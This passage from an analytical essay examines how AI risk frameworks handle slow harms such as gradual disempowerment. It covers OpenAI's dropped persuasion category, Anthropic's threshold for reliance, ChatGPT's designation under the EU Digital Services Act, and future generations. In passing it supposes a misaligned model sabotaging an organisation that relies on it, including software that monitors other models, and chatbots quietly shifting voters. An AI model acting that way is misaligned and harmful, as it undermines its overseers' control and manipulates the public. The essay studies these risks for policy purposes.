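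In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both papers on the grounds that people would notice and resist. In Jedlička's view, the papers treat technology as the main driver of history and consider only feedback that makes things worse, not feedback that slows or reverses a trend. People act on expectations as well as events, so a rumour of bankruptcy can empty a sound bank. Fear of powerful AI could likewise cause strikes, bans or violent conflict well before the technology arrived, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

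This is a fair objection to treating either scenario as a forecast, but it overstates what the papers leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at some length but expect it to fail because competition removes those who hold out. Neither side has strong evidence about whether resistance would succeed. The EU banned nudification apps eleven months after the Grok scandal, so societies can react fairly quickly. But that scandal had shocking pictures and identifiable victims. Workers whose pay is rising while their influence shrinks may have no comparable event to rally around.

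### How OpenAI's criteria screen out slow harms

Two of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger matter most here: the outcome must be "net new" since about 2021, and it must be "instantaneous or irremediable". This is how they might apply to four cases:

| Outcome | Net new? | Instantaneous or irremediable? |
|---|---|---|
| A novice starts a pandemic with a known pathogen | Yes, if the novice could not have done it in 2021 | Yes |
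| A company replaces its call-centre staff with AI | No, companies automated such jobs before | No, the staff can retrain or claim benefits |
| Chatbots slowly shift voters' opinions | Arguably, if they do it at a new scale or cost | Probably not, since opinions can shift back |
| People permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state | Yes | Yes |

The last outcome would meet both criteria, but most of the steps towards it would not. Each step looks familiar and reversible on its own, so an assessor who waited for an irremediable harm would identify it too late to act.

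OpenAI's definition of severe harm is another obstacle because it counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, whereas the economy in the example above grew tenfold. The ability responsible is doing most jobs better than people do, which is also what the companies hope to sell.

A framework like this has good reason to leave out slow harms. Blocking questions about pathogens reduces the risk of a pandemic, but no filter on a model's answers would stop employers from using the model to replace staff. Slow harms also give governments time to respond with taxes, benefits or labour law. But leaving them out works only if somebody else is watching for them.

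### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the Preparedness Framework also tracked persuasion. At the Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for example to swing elections.

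The two main reasons OpenAI gave were that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which are about severe harm, and that many needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of misuse, and its support for state laws on labelling where digital content comes from. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

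The critics whom Goldman and Kahn quoted were not convinced. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said the decision "ignores context", because persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk just as models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving a risk lower priority as their models get closer to posing it. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from doing its share.

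An AI safety researcher at another organisation, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon. AI persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed.

Radsch and OpenAI agree that the danger depends on context, which OpenAI treats as a reason to rely on rules and monitoring instead of a capability threshold. This approach suits organised influence campaigns, which leave traces such as networks of fake accounts, but it is much less likely to catch a small bias in ordinary conversations. If a chatbot with 100 million users moved one in 200 of them from one party to another, 500,000 votes would switch, and this could happen without any single conversation breaking a rule. OpenAI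 has since brought manipulation back in the Frontier Governance Framework, but only as a category without levels, and it calls its approach there "exploratory".

### Anthropic's threshold for reliance

Anthropic's usage threshold comes closer to measuring a slow loss of control. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets.

Two laboratories could use the same model in different ways. In the first, the model suggests code and an engineer checks every line. In the second, it writes and installs most of the code, including the software that monitors other models, and staff read a weekly summary. A capability test would give the same result for both, but a misaligned model could do far more damage in the second. The second laboratory may have reached that position over two years as checking the code came to seem like a waste of time, without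 ever adopting a more capable model.

An organisation's reliance on a model is a form of exposure to risk that it can measure. It could count the changes that no person reviews, list the accounts and machines the model controls, and switch the model off for a day to find out what stops working. If the staff who could do the work by hand have left, the organisation will still depend on the model even if the model scores higher on a safety test.

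The threshold is still much narrower than Kulveit and colleagues' concern. It is about sabotage, whereas in their scenario the models can behave exactly as their owners wish. It is also limited to reliance within an organisation, rather than across a society. If 1,000 hospitals each relied on the same model for a modest share of their decisions, none might seem dangerously dependent, although a country could hardly run its health service without the model. To apply the idea to a whole society, somebody would need data from all the hospitals.

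### The Digital Services Act: counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses a simpler measure of exposure, the number of users. A search engine or online platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess its effects on society at least once a year, even if it has no dangerous ability and has caused no accident.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. As of early December, the main result was a January 2027 deadline for OpenAI to comply. The company will have to assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out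 several of these harms, and the assessment of elections brings back part of what OpenAI dropped in 2025.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment has to cover. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok. But many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of ChatGPT's total. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess too. If it doesn't, the assessment could leave out a teenager's long conversations about suicide, even though it would cover a search for a crisis line.

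Under the law, independent auditors also examine each service's compliance, and approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. This would be a typical slow harm, since it would take the combined effect of many summaries to close a newspaper.

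A yearly assessment suits such harms because it takes place even if nothing dramatic has happened. It would work better with a fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's "net new" criterion. The DSA's trigger, like the user counts in the EU AI Act, misses models that mainly affect people who never use them. Each company also assesses only its own service, so five chatbots with 40 million users each would all stay below the threshold, however similar their effects. The DSA was written for online services that spread information, so it doesn't directly cover lost jobs or a government's growing dependence on AI.

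### When everyone is affected

Impact-based methods have trouble with gradual disempowerment too. The UN Guiding Principles call for studying specific people in a specific context, but gradual disempowerment affects everyone. A company could consult a random sample of the population, but the results might be misleading. In the example of relative disempowerment, workers had become two and a half times as rich, and many would probably welcome the change that was reducing their influence.

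Assessors could learn more about the gradual loss of influence from the people it reaches first. Translators or call-centre workers could describe how quickly they lost bargaining power, whether retraining led to a job, and whether anyone in authority listened. They couldn't say whether the same would happen across the economy.

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of monitoring bodies that would each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across banks. A central authority would still oversee the most advanced models, because decisive risks require a fast response. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much influence people have lost. Some rough indicators already exist, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, but others would be new, such as the proportion of official decisions that a person can still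 overturn.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of reducing the risk has to happen after a model leaves the developer, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. A developer has little control over either, which is a reason to give the task to governments. Deciding when to act is hard because a fall in workers' share from 60% to 55% could be the start of an irreversible decline or an ordinary fluctuation, and nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

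### People who do not exist yet

If the loss of influence is permanent, most of the people it harms haven't been born yet. Product law offers them very little. Claims under the EU's new directive normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, and even the 25-year limit for injuries that are slow to appear would rule out a claim by somebody born 30 years after a model's release.

Human rights law is less settled. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled the country's climate law partly unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court held that the state has a duty towards future generations, but that people who don't yet exist cannot hold rights. The young claimants succeeded because the law threatened their own freedom later in life. A 15-year-old could try a similar argument about AI. It would be much harder to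 prove, because climate scientists can calculate roughly how much carbon a country may still emit, but there is no comparable budget for human influence.

Impact-based assessment also faces the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. A change as large as the automation of most work would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born. Those people could hardly say that the change had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. One answer is that a decision can be wrong even if it leaves no particular person worse off, for instance because it leaves whoever does exist with too little control over their own lives. Impact-based assessment would then have to protect the position of future people without knowing who they will be.

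Advocates have proposed several ways to take future generations into account. The Maastricht Principles, which a group of legal experts adopted in 2023, state that human rights extend to future generations, but they are not binding. Wales went further with a 2015 law that created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies consider long-term effects and make recommendations. The bodies must publish a response, but the commissioner cannot block a decision. A similar office for AI could comment on a company's risk assessment or a ministry's plan to automate its work.

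A representative of future people would have to guess what they want, and could easily mistake their own politics for those people's interests. The safest guess is that future people will want to keep their options open. For example, they may be glad to let AI run their tax office, but would presumably want to be able to change their minds, so a representative could reasonably insist that the office keep enough trained staff and working procedures to take the job back.
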